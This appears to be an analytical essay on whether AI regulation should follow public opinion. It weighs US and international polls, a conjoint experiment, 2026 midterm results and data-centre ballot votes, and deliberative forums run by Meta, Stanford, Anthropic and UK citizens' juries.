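People can support regulation in a poll without giving anything up. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed its development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. A slowdown would be a benefit to them, so the result is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for safety.

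Falling behind another country is more clearly a drawback. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were still split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Many, especially Donald Trump's voters, put a high priority on keeping a lead over countries such as China.

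The results look different when pollsters ask about each aim separately. According to AP, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could call both aims important, so these answers do not show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

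Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each of nine pairs, with three pairs each about work, policing and war.

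Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time compared with 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and respondents could not express a preference between aims. Exactly half of the proposals in those pairs are chosen, whatever people think. If p is the share who choose safety when the two aims compete, then:

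0.56 ≈ 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p

About six in ten choices favoured safety when it competed with innovation, a clear majority but much smaller than the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll. Part of the difference comes from which countries were surveyed, since the preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance.

### Whether the wishes last

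A law can take years to pass and stay in force for decades, so a government needs some confidence that the public will still want it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, and they expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects. They compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents have strongly affected public opinion. A parliament that legislates just after an alarming incident may be responding to opinions that will soon change.

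So far, however, public support for regulation has been fairly steady. In all four Eurobarometer surveys between 2012 and 2024, more than eight in ten Europeans thought robots, and later AI, required careful management. In the United States, Navigator Research found that support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. That is slightly more than chance would explain if each survey questioned about 1,000 people. Panel surveys suggest that many people change their minds about AI within a year, but these changes largely offset each other.

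Legislators can also write laws that depend only on the public's steadier wishes. A law could require independent safety tests and let a regulator decide which systems to test and how. The law would still have public support if people changed their minds about a particular use of AI, such as driverless cars.

### Whether the wishes are specific enough

In the conjoint experiment, people cared much less about who made the rules than about what the rules were for. The gaps between government and company rules, and between international and national ones, were each about 3 points, or a split of about 53 to 47 when the options competed, by the same calculation as before. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between governments and firms. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale, so many seem willing to support almost any regulation.

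American polls on who should regulate AI are just as hard to turn into policy. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to do so, only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry. Many people apparently accept an agency when asked about that proposal alone but prefer something else when given a choice.

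Quinnipiac's question on pace has the same problem. Stopping the development of powerful systems and slowing it down are very different policies, and neither had majority support. Adding them together gives a large majority for caution, but a government would still have to decide whether to order a halt.

A defender of following public opinion can reply that voters rarely design policies on any subject. They can set the aim, such as putting safety before speed, and leave the means to specialists. This is reasonable, but it leaves officials a great deal of discretion. A yearly audit and a mandatory licence to release a model could both count as independent safety standards, although the licence would restrict companies far more. Companies can therefore lobby for the audit and still say they support what the public wants.

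### Elections and the pressure on politicians

Politicians have less reason to resist such lobbying if voters care more about other issues. The salience of AI, meaning its importance to people compared with other issues, has been low. In the poll that Gold describes, AI ranked last of 13 issues among 1,502 registered voters. An organisation launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll. The low ranking is more believable because the organisation had an interest in finding that voters cared about AI.

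AI had become a higher priority for Americans by the midterm elections of November 2026. Navigator Research found that the share who chose it as one of the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

Surveys of voters after the 2026 elections gave very different results on how much AI mattered. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI ranked last among people's reasons for their votes, at 1%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor.

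Both can be right, because a voter may choose a candidate mainly over the cost of living and still count data centres as a major factor, particularly if she blames them for her electricity bill. AI then scores low when a poll asks voters to rank their reasons, even though data centres score high when it asks about them separately. Similarly, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but this does not mean that many would abandon their party over the issue.

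AI companies' backers spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political network supported by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing at its launch in 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but cannot give money to candidates.) Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost anyway. To tell whether the industry's support hurt them, a researcher would have to compare them with similar Republicans without it.

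Voters who wanted to influence AI policy would also have had trouble choosing a party, and polls disagreed about which party the public preferred. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 42% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better, while 29% thought the Republicans would. Two weeks earlier, a New York Times/Siena poll had given Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In the AP-NORC poll, the Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% trusted neither party.

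### Whether politicians and companies lead opinion

If politicians shape what the public wants, they cannot justify a policy by pointing to public support for it. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than supporters of other parties to favour moderating AI. The paper attributes this to signals from party leaders, though people also choose parties whose views they already share.

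AI could make public opinion easier to shape. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a governing elite can pay to change what the public wants. In the model, any such effort pushes the public towards greater division, and cheaper persuasion speeds this up. An elite that is unsure which policy it will want later may benefit from a closely divided public, because it would have to persuade only a few people to get a majority. The model shows what could happen under its assumptions and is not evidence that anyone has done this.

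President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Even so, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 61% wanted more regulation. Most Republicans had therefore not adopted his position, although the Politico poll suggests that many of his voters shared his concern about falling behind.

Most Americans had already told YouGov in July 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly when some company leaders called for a slowdown that September. The leaders' calls may have increased public demand for a slowdown, but they cannot have created it.

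### Whether policy follows opinion

Strong public support often fails to produce a law. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Once they accounted for what rich people and organised interests wanted, they found that average citizens had almost no influence. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, so the public often got what it wanted even if its views weren't the cause.

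AI policy has most clearly followed public opinion where citizens voted on it directly. In November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions.

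These votes show that opposition to data centres persists when people vote on an actual measure. They are a weaker guide to AI regulation, because many voters were worried about electricity, water and the local environment. The places that held votes were also not a random sample of the country.

Some elected politicians seem to have responded too. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen their internal polls.

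National policy on AI has followed opinion less closely. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI among the issues on which the president disagrees with voters. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach comes closest to what people want in the seven countries they studied, and that the American emphasis on innovation and the market is furthest from what people want, even in the US.

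Their claim that Chinese policy diverges from public preferences on whether to regulate nationally or internationally is less convincing, because it is true only of the average across all seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation by the government and showed no significant preference for safety over innovation, so their answers fit their government's policy fairly well. Some may have been reluctant to criticise it in a survey.

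### Deliberation as a remedy

Deliberation is structured discussion among ordinary citizens who have received balanced information. It could help with two weaknesses of polls, because participants learn about the subject first and then consider specific proposals. It might also produce views that last longer than a reaction to the week's news.

The social media company Meta held a large exercise of this kind with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups by video, and put questions to experts with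 competing views. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without taking part.

| Share who thought AI had a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants in all four countries became more positive about AI. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, so participants did not simply absorb a favourable message. Some of the change in attitudes may have come from trying chatbots rather than from the discussion, since the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys.

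It is doubtful that Chang and colleagues' results apply to each country's whole population, though they say so and call the participants highly representative. YouGov recruited the participants from its volunteer panels, and only about 9% of those it first interviewed took part. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, but ten months later Pew found that only 33% of US adults had. Weighting by age, sex and education would not correct for such a large difference in experience with the technology under discussion.

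In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before completing an action. This finding is more useful to a company than a poll showing only that people are uncomfortable, because it identifies a condition that would change their answer.

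Anthropic tried a different method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Researchers turned the widely supported statements into principles and trained an experimental model to follow them. The principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's principles. But participants did not discuss the statements or question experts, so the process was closer to an unusually open survey than to deliberation.

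Citizens' juries are smaller than polls and take longer. In Britain in 2019, two juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. They put accuracy first in healthcare but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A poll that asked only whether AI should explain its decisions would probably not have shown this difference.

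### Whether deliberation has changed anything

A few of these exercises had a traceable effect. Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from its public exercise and used it in training Claude 3, a model released in 2024. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, drew on them for its non-binding 2020 guidance for organisations on explaining AI decisions.

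The effect of the Stanford forums is harder to find. When the lab and Meta announced the 2025 results, neither mentioned a product that had changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. If participants ask for what a company was already planning, nobody can tell whether they influenced it. After the 2023 forum, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to bring such input into its system.

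Companies also choose the questions. For a forum in October 2024, Meta and Stanford asked how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", according to *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. That wording assumes that agents should do so. The guiding questions for the later forum were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Participants could say in discussion that companies should not release agents yet, but whether to release them yet was not one of the guiding questions.

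Outside academics and non-profit organisations did check the forums' 2025 briefing materials for balance. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says that Meta publishes the results so that governments and other companies can use them. Publication also lets critics see which questions the organisers left out. But reviewers can make the information fair without changing the agenda, and a company can still ignore any answer it dislikes. A public body could let participants set part of the agenda and commit in advance to responding to each recommendation.
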